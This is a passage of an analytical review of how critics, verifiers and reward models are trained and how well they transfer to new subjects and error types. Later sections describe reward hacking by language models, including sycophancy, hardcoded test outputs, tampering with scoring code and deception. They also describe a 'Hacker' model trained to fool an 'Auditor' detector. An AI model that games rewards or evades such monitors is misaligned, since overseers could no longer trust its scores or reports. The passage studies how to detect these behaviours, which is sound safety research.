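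The gains varied widely. Qwen3-4B's average on the logical reasoning tests fell slightly. Some of the largest gains are measured against models that ordinary reinforcement learning had made worse. On one science test, when a user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72% before any training, 14% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92% after training with inserted errors. Still, several models improved on question sets they had not trained on, so they had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

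The two studies measure different abilities. A critic has to assess the answer it is given. Nam and colleagues' models could succeed by ignoring the wrong answer and solving the question afresh, which the reward encouraged, and they never had to say what was wrong with it.

The benefits were much less consistent when the mistakes were the models' own. Each model could try a question up to three times, seeing its earlier attempts but getting no feedback. On the graduate-level questions, Gemma reached 34.9% by the third attempt, compared with 26.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The two Qwen models gained only about one point each, equivalent to two questions on this test. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a misleading context and correcting one's own mistakes are different skills. A model that generates a wrong answer itself may also be unable to solve the problem, and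 learning to resist the context won't give it that ability.

Reinforcement learning can therefore make artificial errors useful, at least for this narrower purpose. This does not show that it would do the same for a critic, because a critic's reward would have to depend on finding the fault.

### Choosing captions and images

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests graders more directly. The team built small reward models for systems that handle both text and images. They kept the underlying model, Qwen3-VL, fixed. It turns an image and a caption into a long list of numbers, and the team trained only a "head", a set of weights that combines those numbers into a score. The smallest head had 2,048 weights.

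The first heads learned from altered captions. For example, the software might change "red" to "blue" in a person's caption, "two brown horses beside a red fence", and the head learned to score the original higher. Other alterations reordered the sentences, attached the end of another caption or substituted a caption for a different image. This method needed no human labels, and the largest of these heads scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of how often a grader agrees with people's choices between answers, compared with GPT-4o's published score of 65.8%.

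The team then tried the heads in best-of-N selection. A model wrote 16 captions for each photograph, and each head picked one. The table gives the share of chosen captions that mentioned an object not in the photograph, averaged over four sets of captions.

| Who chooses the caption | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the model writes a single caption) | 37.1% |
| Random choice among 16 | 39.1% |
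| Head trained on altered captions | 39.7% |
| Head trained on the model's own outputs | 32.1% |
| A perfect selector | 7.7% |

The head trained on altered captions was no better than chance at this. The team trained the other head on outputs from the models whose captions it would later judge, using programs to check the outputs and pairing correct ones with wrong ones for the same prompt. That gave only 3,462 pairs, compared with 15,000 altered captions, but this head chose noticeably better captions. It still did so on one set of captions held out of training, although they described photographs from the same collection as some of the training examples.

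The improvement is real but narrow. The same program labelled the training captions and scored the results. It checks for a fixed list of objects, so the head may have learned to avoid mentioning those objects without becoming more accurate about colours, actions or anything else. The head also falls far short of the perfect selector.

The head trained on the model's own outputs scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 67.9% for the head it replaced. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs, about 70% of which concerned right and wrong answers to questions. The benchmark instead compares answers by other models, with faults that annotators selected. A developer choosing by benchmark score would have kept the earlier head, even though it was worse at the job.

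This trade-off may be avoidable. Using a somewhat larger underlying model, the team took the head trained on altered captions and trained it further on verified outputs. Its benchmark score rose slightly, from 68.0% to 69.0%. The team doesn't report how well that version selected captions, so it's unclear whether one head can do well at both the benchmark and caption selection.

The team repeated the experiment with generated images. An image model produced 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and a program checked whether the chosen picture had the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. Pictures chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. The pass rate was 6.5 percentage points lower when a head trained on altered captions chose the pictures.

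That figure makes training on artificial errors look worse than it is, because this head was trained on text and then used to judge pictures. Heads trained on pictures with planted errors did 2.5 points better than random. A head trained on the image model's own successes and failures did 5.4 points better than random. These last two results are the fair comparison, and the 2.9-point difference between them is modest for a test of 160 prompts.

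### Whose mistakes should a critic learn from?

Measuring how much on-policy errors matter would require training the same critic separately on three kinds of data: the judged model's own mistakes, another model's mistakes, and examples made from written descriptions of mistakes. The amount of data and the quality of the labels would have to be the same each time. I know of no study that does this, so the evidence for using on-policy errors comes from partial comparisons.

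In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe a head trained on captions written by the model under review, some of which had errors planted in them. The good and bad examples therefore came from the same model as the captions the head would later judge, but the head still chose captions no better than chance. A head trained on the model's natural errors did better, which suggests that the errors themselves have to come from the judged model, and that matching its writing style isn't enough. However, the second head also learned from questions and answers, which may explain some of the difference.

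CriticGPT is a partial counterexample, because removing the planted bugs from its training data made it worse, even though the remaining code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. A model's own mistakes are useful for training a critic only if they can be labeled reliably. Raters often disagreed about that code, whereas a program could label the errors in Li and colleagues' experiments.

There is even less evidence about written descriptions. A developer usually has to turn a description into examples, often by asking a language model to make the mistake. The Berkeley team tried this in early experiments for its multiplication and Sudoku study. The model often wrote that it was making a mistake, or made one that no solver would plausibly make. The team suggests that better prompts could help, but expects that writing them would become much like building an error generator by hand.

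On-policy errors also go out of date. Once a developer updates the judged model, the errors collected from the old version become second-hand, and the new version may no longer make the errors the critic detects best. To keep up, the critic needs labelled errors from each new version.

### Separating the causes

"Distribution shift" is an accurate name for all of this but isn't much help to a developer, because different mismatches need different remedies.

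An artificial error may leave traces that have nothing to do with the fault. Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer captions by people over captions by a model, and it learned to tell whether a person or a model had written a caption. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, it scored 36%, well below chance, and it picked captions that mentioned more absent objects than random choice did. A critic that learns from good answers by one model and bad answers by another could similarly learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is good.

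Altering the captions also left a trace in their length, making them about 5% shorter than the originals on average. On one benchmark category where length reveals the answer, a head on the smallest underlying model scored 99.8%, while a head on a larger model scored 18.7%. One head favoured short answers and the other favoured long ones, although both had trained on the same kind of data.

A developer can test whether a critic relies on traces of editing by making edits that leave an answer correct. Li and colleagues did this with captions. The smaller head preferred the original to a true edited version 51% of the time and the larger one 29%, so neither was simply penalising edited text. A judge that picked whichever caption the underlying model assigned the higher probability chose the original 91% of the time. A critic that fails this test needs examples with fewer such traces, because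 more of the same examples would strengthen its reliance on them.

The wrong mix of errors is a different problem, because every training example may be perfectly realistic. Li and colleagues' formula for an idealised version of their reward model shows how the mix determines what a head learns. In simplified form, it is

weights = constant × average of [ m × (good − bad) ]

Here "good" and "bad" are the lists of numbers that describe the two captions in a pair, and m is the probability that the head still ranks the bad caption above the good one. Suppose one number measures whether the colours are right and another whether the objects are right. If the training pairs differ only in colour, "good − bad" is always zero for objects, so the head gives objects no weight. It will score a caption with an invented dog as highly as the same caption without the dog.

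The team saw a milder version of this when they trained two heads on different parts of the same set of altered captions. One head was trained on edits that CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, could detect, and the other on edits that it couldn't. The heads scored almost the same on one benchmark, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On a set of questions about invented content, one scored 78.4% and the other 72.0%, but the lower scorer did better on reasoning. The critic CriticGPT had the same problem, overlooking types of error that contractors rarely planted. The remedy is to find out which errors occur in use and add examples of those.

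Missed errors that depend on context are harder to fix, because a critic can miss them even when its training covers every type of error. A comparison by He and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of context. Two bug detectors had the same first phase of training, and in the second phase they saw the same kind of bug among the same large amount of correct code. The only difference was that one saw injected bugs in the second phase and the other saw real ones. The detector trained on real bugs caught 46 misused variables, compared with 21 for the other, and 216 wrong operators, compared with 29.

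Some of the jump for operators probably comes from style conventions that the detector learned from real fixes and that also appear among the "real bugs" in the test. This objection applies less to the variable result, where the number of catches still doubled. Neither result separates the effect of context from that of subtler traces of injection. A stronger test would plant a copy of the model's exact mistake at a step where the model tends to make it. The Berkeley team's software could already produce many of the errors needed if someone specified where to put them.

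Training on too few correct examples causes false alarms more than missed errors. In a study by He and colleagues, the second phase of training used the same real bugs with varying amounts of correct code. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds for raising an alarm, so a detector can't improve its score just by becoming more cautious. With one correct function per bug, average precision was 7.4 for variable misuse and 19.8 for wrong operators. With all the correct code included, it rose to 21.0 and 39.9.

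This is the easiest of the four problems to fix, since developers have plenty of code that is probably correct. But correct code can't make up for unrealistic bugs. When the second phase combined correct code with more injected bugs, the detector for misused variables went from about 3,470 alarms to 59, but the number of bugs it caught also fell, from 119 to 21.

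## Do critics carry over to subjects and tasks they were not trained on?

A program can label examples in mathematics or code by checking a sum or running a test, but judging a biology analysis or a legal argument takes an expert. Developers would therefore like to train a critic on mathematics or code and use it in other subjects. The bug detectors and caption graders described so far were tested on errors from new sources, but in subjects they had been trained on.

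### Five small reasoning tasks

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They had PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model of the time, solve problems from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right sequence. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 of these solutions, with the first wrong step marked in each faulty one. At least three people checked each solution, except in the bracket task, where a program did most of the checking.

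In one solution, the model sorts "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", but the final list has it in the right place. The fourth step still counts as the first mistake.

The team trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, on four of the five tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each task had been the test task once. The classifier got credit only for naming the exact step where the mistake occurred, or for correctly reporting that there was no mistake. Unicorn made all the errors, so this tested the classifier on new tasks but not on errors from a new model. The last column of this table is calculated from the published counts.

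| Task held out of training | Trained classifier | Unicorn, asked once per solution | Unicorn, best of three ways of asking | Always answering "no mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| Swapped objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | 55.7% | 13.3% |
| Order from clues | 6.0% | 6.7% | 38.0% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 20.7% |
| Brackets | 33.6% | 11.0% | 17.9% | 7.9% or 34.1% |

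The classifier outscored Unicorn on four of the five tasks when the team asked Unicorn only once per solution. But Unicorn did much better on two of the tasks when the team asked it about each step separately. GPT-4, asked the same way, scored between 43% and 68% and outscored the classifier on every task.

The largest gain, on brackets, is probably an artefact, because the classifier and Unicorn seem to have been tested on different sets of solutions. The classifier's score of 33.57% matches 331 correct answers out of all 986 bracket solutions, but no whole number of correct answers out of the 592 solutions used to test Unicorn gives that score. A much larger share of the full set is free of mistakes, so always answering "no mistake" would score 34.1% there, slightly more than the classifier. The clearest evidence of transfer therefore comes from word sorting and swapped objects.

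Tyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate a classifier would have to be to be useful for correction. They simulated classifiers that sometimes gave the true location of the mistake and otherwise gave a wrong one. Unicorn then rewrote the indicated step and continued from there. On most tasks, once the classifier was about 60–70% accurate, the share of wrong answers Unicorn fixed was larger than the share of right answers it spoiled. The trained classifier never exceeded 38% accuracy.

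That threshold treats right and wrong answers as equally common. On the swapped-objects task, rewriting repaired 43.9% of wrong answers when the model was given the exact location of each mistake. It also spoiled 6.7% of right answers, because some solutions reach the right answer despite a mistake. At these rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. If a model starts above about 87%, this method of correction lowers its accuracy even with a perfect classifier.

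### Training Scout

Rahman and colleagues ran a more ambitious test with Scout, a small verifier with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,904 runs from their TRAVERSE project in which an agent repaired software or worked in a computer terminal. People had marked the mistakes in these runs. The team kept all the biology runs out of training.

The labels said which steps were wrong but not why, so the team gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and asked for a step-by-step analysis. If the verdicts in the analysis didn't match the labels exactly, Gemini had to write another. Scout started as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an existing reasoning model, and first learned to imitate these analyses. Gemini had the labels when it wrote its reasons, so some of the reasons may be justifications that no reader would have found without the labels.

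The next stage was reinforcement learning on the same runs. Scout wrote four analyses of each run, software scored them against the labels, and training raised the probability of the analyses that scored above the average for that run.

Choosing a score was difficult because only about 9% of the steps in the labelled runs were wrong, so a verifier that called every step correct would be right about 91% of the time. One remedy is to measure recall separately on correct and incorrect steps and average the two.

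| What the verifier does | Recall on correct steps | Recall on incorrect steps | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Flags everything | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Catches one mistake, flags nine sound steps | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Catches two mistakes, flags nine sound steps | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

With the average, a verifier that flags nothing gets as much reward as one that has started to find mistakes, so training does little to change it. With the product, it gets no reward until it catches its first mistake.

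Some published graders rarely flag errors. *PRMBench* (2025), a test of process reward models, reports that ReasonEval-7B was 95.5% accurate on sound cases and 21.2% accurate on faulty ones. The average of the two scores is 58%, which looks respectable, but their product is only 0.20.

Scout's full reward is

0.7 × step score + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

On a faulty run, the step score is the product. On a run with no mistakes, it is 1 if Scout flags nothing and 0 otherwise. The verdict term covers the case where all four analyses of a faulty run miss every mistake. Their products would all be zero, so training would have no basis for favoring one analysis over another. With the verdict term, an analysis that flags any step of a faulty run earns at least 0.3, even if the flagged step was sound.

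A verifier still scores well for flagging nothing on a sound run, as it should. Of the 2,416 labelled runs from which the team drew Scout's training set, 1,328 had no marked mistake, so a verifier that never flagged anything would average about 0.55. If the score used the average instead of the product, that verifier would get 0.71.

The reward also counts every mistake equally, although the main test, localisation, requires finding only the earliest. A verifier that missed the first of three mistakes and caught the other two, with no false alarms, would have a step score of 0.67 and still fail the localisation test.

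### Scout on scientific runs

The team tested Scout on 258 unseen terminal and software runs, about half of them faulty, and on the biology runs. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located failures far better than the six large general models they had tested, each of which found the exact first mistake in less than a third of faulty software or terminal runs. They also report that this ability transferred to the science runs.

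Part of Scout's lead may come from learning these annotators' habits. Deciding where a mistake begins takes judgement, and Scout was trained on almost two thousand of their decisions, while the general models were given only a written definition. The same labelling rules applied to the biology runs, so this advantage would carry over there too.

The science test is also small. Only 38 of its 102 runs failed, so one run changes the localisation score by 2.6 percentage points. GPT-5.5, the best general model on this test, found the exact first mistake in 24 of the 38 (63%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 77%). A test this size can detect a large difference between two verifiers but not a modest one. The faulty biology runs were also short, averaging 12 steps compared with 35 for faulty terminal runs, so a verifier had fewer steps to choose from.

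The test was demanding in other respects. The subject was new, the agent software was different, and GPT-5 was the only model that had produced both biology runs and terminal and software runs.

The mistakes themselves may still have been familiar to Scout. An agent analysing gene data can assume that a file has a column it lacks, repeat a failed command or announce a result without checking it, just as an agent repairing software can. Rahman and colleagues sorted all the marked mistakes by type only for the terminal and software runs, so nobody knows how many of the biology mistakes were of types rare or absent in Scout's training. Success on these runs is therefore much weaker evidence that Scout can recognise a new kind of error than that it can handle a new subject.

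### Choosing among an agent's attempts

The team also used Scout for best-of-N selection. It read several attempts at each task and picked the one it rated most likely to be correct.

| Benchmark | Success without selection | Success when Scout chose |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% |

The size of the gain on software repairs depends on the comparison. Scout's 78.0% is 2.4 points above the 75.6% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored with a single attempt. The best listed agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 76.8% with a single attempt, which reduces Scout's advantage to 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. When Gemini 3.0 Flash did the choosing instead, success was 77.4%, three problems fewer than with Scout.

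The gain on terminal tasks is larger, at 8.4 points, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain amounts to between seven and eight tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, scored 84.3%, which is about five tasks fewer than Scout.

Another reason for caution about both gains is that Scout may have trained on other attempts at some of the problems in the selection test. The team removed overlaps between Scout's training data and the runs in its localisation test, but some of the labelled software runs came from SWE-bench Verified, and the selection test used all 500 of that benchmark's problems. The terminal tasks may overlap in the same way.

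Both benchmarks also cover subjects that Scout trained on, so neither gain shows whether it could choose well among attempts in a new one.

### The same judge can be timid in one subject and trigger-happy in another

A verifier that alerts a person needs a threshold for how bad a run must be to flag, and that threshold may not carry over to a new subject. The general models in the TRAVERSE study had no special training on any of its subjects, yet how readily they raised an alarm varied greatly. Some of these figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are published scores, and the rest are calculated from them.

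| Subject | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 32% | 17% |
| Terminal tasks | 92% | 51% |
| Biology | 58% | 0% |

On terminal tasks, this judge would wrongly flag half of the sound runs, but a developer who tested it only on biology would conclude that its alarms could be trusted completely. Setting a different threshold for each subject can correct this, but it requires labelled examples from the new subject, which the developer was hoping to do without.

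### Mathematics graders in other subjects

Most process reward models are trained on mathematics, where labels are plentiful. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports how well one such model finds errors in six subjects, using an F1 score that combines its accuracy on faulty and correct solutions.

| Subject | F1 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.5 |
| Chemistry | 39.5 |
| Physics | 36.4 |
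| Medicine | 23.5 |
| Biology | 22.8 |
| Logic | 19.0 |

Outside mathematics, the grader did best on chemistry and physics, perhaps because many of their problems involve calculation. But the table alone doesn't show whether it did worse on other subjects because they were unfamiliar or because they were harder. Errors in medical reasoning may be difficult for any grader of this size to detect, even one trained on medicine.

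*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a grader on step labels from 14 subjects, including physics, law and health, and tested it on new questions from the same subjects. The grader scored 49.5. This is only loosely comparable to the low scores in medicine and biology, because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that those scores are at least partly due to a lack of training in those subjects, and that a score near 100 was never realistic.

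The same paper also tests a version of the grader that needs less detailed labels. It was trained only on whether each solution contained an error, not on which step was wrong, and it scored 46.0. A developer moving into a new subject might therefore get most of the benefit from one label per solution. An expert would still have to read the reasoning, because a correct final answer can follow from a faulty step.

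Transfer from logic to mathematics has been similarly weak. Chi and Wang's grader got better at finding mathematical errors as it was trained on more logic stories, but its scores stayed low. CriticGPT did find serious faults in answers that weren't code, but it began as GPT-4, a general model that had already been trained on many other subjects.

A grader can score lower in a new subject because the labelling rules may have changed, as well as because the errors are unfamiliar. VersaPRM and ProcessBench, for example, treat poorly justified steps differently. A grader could therefore analyse a chemistry solution correctly and still give verdicts that don't match the labels.

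The training method also matters. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* compares two graders that started from the same model and learned from the same human labels, PRM800K. One learned to classify steps and the other to predict a numerical score. The second did better on every benchmark, so a grader that does poorly in a new subject does not always need different data.

### Harder problems in the same subject

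Critics can also struggle with harder problems in the same subject. On ProcessBench, Gadetsky and colleagues found that a prompted judge caught fewer errors in the harder sets of mathematics problems, and that their trained grader outperformed the judge by the most on those sets. This is encouraging for training, but an error in an olympiad proof may also be a different kind of error from a slip in school arithmetic, so the effects of difficulty and error type are hard to separate.

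*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studies value models, which estimate how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed and don't look for particular faults. The team trained them on one collection of mathematics problems and tested them on easier and harder mathematics and on graduate-level science. A model that wrote out its assessment held up better under these changes in difficulty and subject than one that only produced a number.

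Rahman and colleagues report that general models were less accurate at locating the first mistake in longer agent runs, even within one subject. Measuring accuracy by distance in steps is slightly unfair, since a guess can miss by 60 steps in a long run but not in a run of ten.

### Equal scores at home, unequal scores elsewhere

The most striking failure in a new setting comes from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which tests graders that check translations from ordinary language into logical formulas. The team trained the graders on one style of problem and tested them, without further training, on six others. It measured AUROC, the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages in this table are calculated from the published scores.

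| Grader | Familiar style | Average over six new styles | Range over the new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 0.762 | 0.54 | 0.509–0.577 |
| Process reward model | 0.756 | 0.69 | 0.559–0.797 |
| Generative verifier, simpler version | 0.956 | 0.74 | 0.593–0.831 |
| Generative verifier, final version | 0.961 | 0.85 | 0.642–0.964 |

The outcome reward model was useful on familiar problems but barely better than chance on all six new styles. The process reward model was slightly worse on familiar problems but much better on the new styles. The two versions of the generative verifier, which gives its verdict through the language model's ordinary text output instead of an added scoring layer, also performed nearly equally on familiar problems but very differently on the new styles. A developer who compared these graders only on familiar problems could not have predicted either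 difference.

The final version did as well on one new style as on its training style, but scored a third lower on another. A single "unseen" test could therefore make the same grader look excellent or mediocre. The faulty translations were made by altering correct ones, so none of these scores measures how well the graders would catch a model's natural mistakes.

Adding more examples from a related source can make transfer worse. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) adapts small verifiers to LLM-AggreFact, a test of whether a document supports a claim, using training examples from other fact-checking collections. With more of these examples, accuracy on the test eventually fell in all three versions of the verifier. The paper attributes this to distribution shift, which is plausible because the extra examples could teach the verifiers patterns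 specific to the other collections.

The two versions that had already learned to check a wide range of written criteria did better than the third when examples were scarce. One of them lost much of this advantage as it was trained on more data, while the other, trained with a penalty for drifting too far, kept more of it. Averaged over all training sizes on six benchmarks, the version with the penalty scored 0.789, the one without it 0.772, and the one with no broad training 0.736. These differences are modest, and the penalty did not prevent the decline on LLM-AggreFact.

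### From text to physical tasks

*TrajAD* (2026) tests a bigger change of subject. It trained a detector of faulty agent runs on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks. The detector beat an untrained baseline on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. Some of that improvement could come from learning how to read a run and report a fault in the required form, which training on any subject would teach. The study held out only embodied tasks, so the result doesn't show whether detectors would transfer equally well to the other four subjects.

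*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi et al., 2026) also studied embodied agents, including ones that rearrange objects in a simulated house. A verifier chose among the agent's possible actions. It helped on tasks outside the training distribution only if the researchers had trained it to do this, partly on synthetic errors. The verifier had trained in the same kind of environment, so only the tasks were new. Synthetic errors were still useful here, although they had been a poor guide to natural errors in the self-correction and caption experiments.

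### A large gap without any change of subject

A judge's accuracy can drop on a new test for reasons other than a change of subject. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. The system rewrote the judge's prompt, without training the model, until the judge's ratings exactly matched those of senior engineers on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full suite of 54 directories, the judge with the same prompt matched the reference ratings only 51.9% of the time.

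The full suite includes the 15 directories used for tuning, so the true gap is probably wider. If the judge matched 12 of those 15 and 28 of all 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The subject, rating scale and judge were the same throughout, but the optimiser had found a prompt that suited those 15 directories.

The numbers are rough. Another passage in the paper gives the size of the tuning subset as 10, and each result comes from a single run. The engineers rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the reference ratings. Even so, a judge's score on the examples used to tune it is a poor baseline for measuring transfer. Measuring the loss from moving to a new subject requires comparing scores on fresh examples from the old subject and the new one, and a developer with only 15 examples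 has none to spare for that.

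## Do critics detect kinds of error absent from their training, and does variety help?

Scout's success on biology runs may have involved only familiar types of mistake. To test whether a critic can recognise new types, researchers have to keep the subject the same and change only the errors.

### Removing one type from training

Suppose a team has faulty programs with five types of bug and wants to know whether a critic could catch off-by-one errors (loops that run one time too many or too few) without any examples of them. The team trains two critics from the same starting model:

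- one on all five types, with 2,000 examples of each
- one on the other four types, with 2,500 examples of each

Both critics are trained on 10,000 faulty programs and the same correct ones. The team then sets each critic's threshold so that both wrongly flag the same share of correct programs, and tests them on new programs with off-by-one errors. Without this adjustment, a critic could do well on the missing type just by flagging more programs.

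The starting model needs the same test, because it may already catch some of these errors. The share of the training benefit that carries over to the missing type is

(recall without the type − recall before training) / (recall with the type − recall before training)

Suppose the starting model catches 30% of off-by-one errors, the critic trained without examples of them catches 45%, and the critic trained with examples catches 80% (invented figures). Training without the examples then produces 15 of the 50 percentage points gained with them, a share of 30%. The 45% alone would greatly overstate the transfer, because the starting model already caught 30%. The result could also depend on which error type the team removed, so the team should repeat the test with each of the five types.

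### Types that only look new

A type can be missing from the training labels but not from the training examples. Several cases come from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task intended. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined examples from eleven public datasets and sorted them into six categories:

- **Output style gaming:** padding an answer with features that a scoring rule counts, such as positive words.
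- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.
- **Evaluation gaming:** passing a check without solving the task, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the code.
- **Environment exploitation:** interfering with the system that runs the test, such as its time limit.
- **Reward tampering:** rewriting the code that computes the score.
- **Deception:** hiding what the model did or how it got its result.

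These categories overlap. Evaluation gaming includes modifying tests, which is much the same as replacing a grading function with one that always returns a pass, an example of reward tampering. Removing reward tampering from the training data could therefore leave very similar examples labelled as evaluation gaming. Finer categories don't solve this, since labellers often disagree about them.

Some examples also contain more than one type. Runs in MALT, a dataset from the evaluation organisation METR, can have several labels. RH-Detect keeps only one label per run, using a fixed order that puts sabotage ahead of hardcoded solutions. It therefore files a run with both labels under deception, so a researcher who removed evaluation gaming from the training data would still train on that run's hardcoded solution.

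Even a few leaked examples could matter. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues trained detectors to tell one class of photographs from all others in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022). A detector trained with a single well-chosen photograph from outside the class reached an AUROC of 0.793 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Knowledge from pretraining is harder to exclude because a language model may have read about a type of error before it was trained as a critic. Liznerski and colleagues raise the same concern about image models, whose pretraining data may include the supposedly unseen objects. They note that when the developers of one such model, CLIP, removed overlapping images from its training data, average performance hardly fell. That is reassuring for those benchmarks, but the effect on a particular type could still be large.

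Language models seem to learn a substantial amount about reward hacking in pretraining. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat and found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting the unambiguous cases. Quan and colleagues tested six general models as detectors without further training. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, omitting sycophancy because it appears only in RH-Detect's multiple-choice questions.

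| Category | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | 99.1% | 99.7% | 57.8% | 334 |
| Output style gaming | 95.3% | 94.7% | 66.2% | 2,261 |
| Deception | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 407 |
| Evaluation gaming | 90.5% | 91.7% | 85.6% | 1,976 |
| Environment exploitation | 72.1% | 67.4% | 79.1% | 43 |

If a developer trained Qwen or Gemini on everything except reward tampering, high accuracy on reward tampering would be almost no evidence that the training had helped. An effect would be easier to measure in GPT-5 Nano, although its low scores are partly due to false alarms on 35% of the clean responses. The figures for environment exploitation come from at most 43 examples, so the gap between Qwen and Gemini there is only about two examples.

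### Flattery, padding and gamed tests

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on one kind of reward hacking at a time and tested it on the others. The detector, called the Auditor, takes as input 4,096 numbers from the layer of the reward model just before the final score, rather than the text of the answer. It outputs the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The idea is that a padded answer and a good one may earn the same score but produce different patterns inside the reward model.

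The Auditor learns from two groups of answers. The "genuine" ones are answers that people preferred in the reward model's own training data. The "exploitative" ones come from a second language model, the Hacker, which learns by reinforcement learning to score highly without being caught. Its reward is

reward-model score + 0.5 × ln(Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)

An answer that the Auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine loses about 0.05 points, while one rated 10% likely loses about 1.15. Another penalty keeps the Hacker's writing close to the original model's, so the Hacker can't score highly with gibberish.

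The two models train in turns:

1. During a warm-up of 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's.
2. After that, the Auditor trains only when its recent scores show that the Hacker is evading it, which stops it from getting too far ahead.
3. In each round, some of the exploitative examples come from a store of up to 1,000 earlier answers that scored highly and got past the Auditor. This stops the Auditor from forgetting old tricks while it learns new ones.

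The Auditor's training penalises wrong verdicts. It also includes a contrastive term, which pulls together the internal representations of answers with the same label and pushes apart those of answers with different labels. Adding this term raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82, according to an appendix.

Beigi and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, a model could win approval by giving up a correct answer when the user disagreed. In the second, it could score highly by writing too much. In the third, it could see some of the tests for a programming problem and hardcode their outputs or alter their checks. The table gives the AUROC for every combination of training and test task.

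| Auditor trained on | Tested on flattery | Tested on excessive length | Tested on code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Excessive length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

Training on either flattery or excessive length helped Auditors detect the other. The Auditor trained on flattery had 93% of the specialist's advantage over guessing (a score of 0.5) on length, and the one trained on length had 78% on flattery. On code gaming, these two Auditors had only 24% and 15% of the specialist's advantage, respectively. Training on code gaming transferred slightly better to the other two errors, with 38% on flattery and 31% on length.

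A plot of the reward model's internal numbers fits this pattern. Flattering and overlong answers occupied almost the same region, while gamed code formed a separate cluster nearby. The researchers suggest that flattery and padding both exploit superficial signs of helpfulness. They conclude that a developer worried about code gaming probably needs examples of it, and the scores of 0.55 and 0.58 support this advice.

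However, the code tests involve programs instead of prose, so the low scores may reflect an unfamiliar subject as much as an unfamiliar exploit. A cleaner experiment would use only code, for instance by training an Auditor on altered tests and then testing it on hardcoded outputs.

An Auditor could also get some of its accuracy by recognising the Hacker's writing. In the training data, every answer labelled genuine comes from the preference dataset and every answer labelled exploitative comes from the Hacker, including answers from early in training, when the Hacker had barely learned to cheat. The team took the prompts for both groups from the same distribution, which keeps the prompts from giving away the label, but the writing style still could. If the Hackers for flattery and length write alike, that would also make the two exploits look more similar than they are.

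### One task or all three

Beigi and colleagues also trained the Auditor on all three tasks together, but they don't report an AUROC for that version. They report only how much another model still misbehaved after they trained it using the Auditor to reduce the rewards for suspicious answers.

| Auditor trained on | Flattery rate | Average length (tokens) | Code-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
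| The task being tested | 38.4% | 162 | 19.6% |
| The better of the other two tasks | 42.1% | 178 | 48.2% |
| All three tasks | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

One Auditor trained on everything did almost as well as three specialists, which is useful to a developer who knows what to look for. The small deficits probably don't mean much, because an appendix gives a flattery rate of 36.4% for what appears to be the same default set-up that scored 38.4% in the main results.

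This comparison can't show whether variety helps with unseen types of error, because the Auditor trained on all three tasks had seen every type in the test. Showing that would require training on two tasks and testing on the third, which the team didn't do. They also don't say whether the combined training set was the same size as the single-task ones, so the comparison may mix the effect of variety with the effect of training set size.

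### Leaving out a whole dataset

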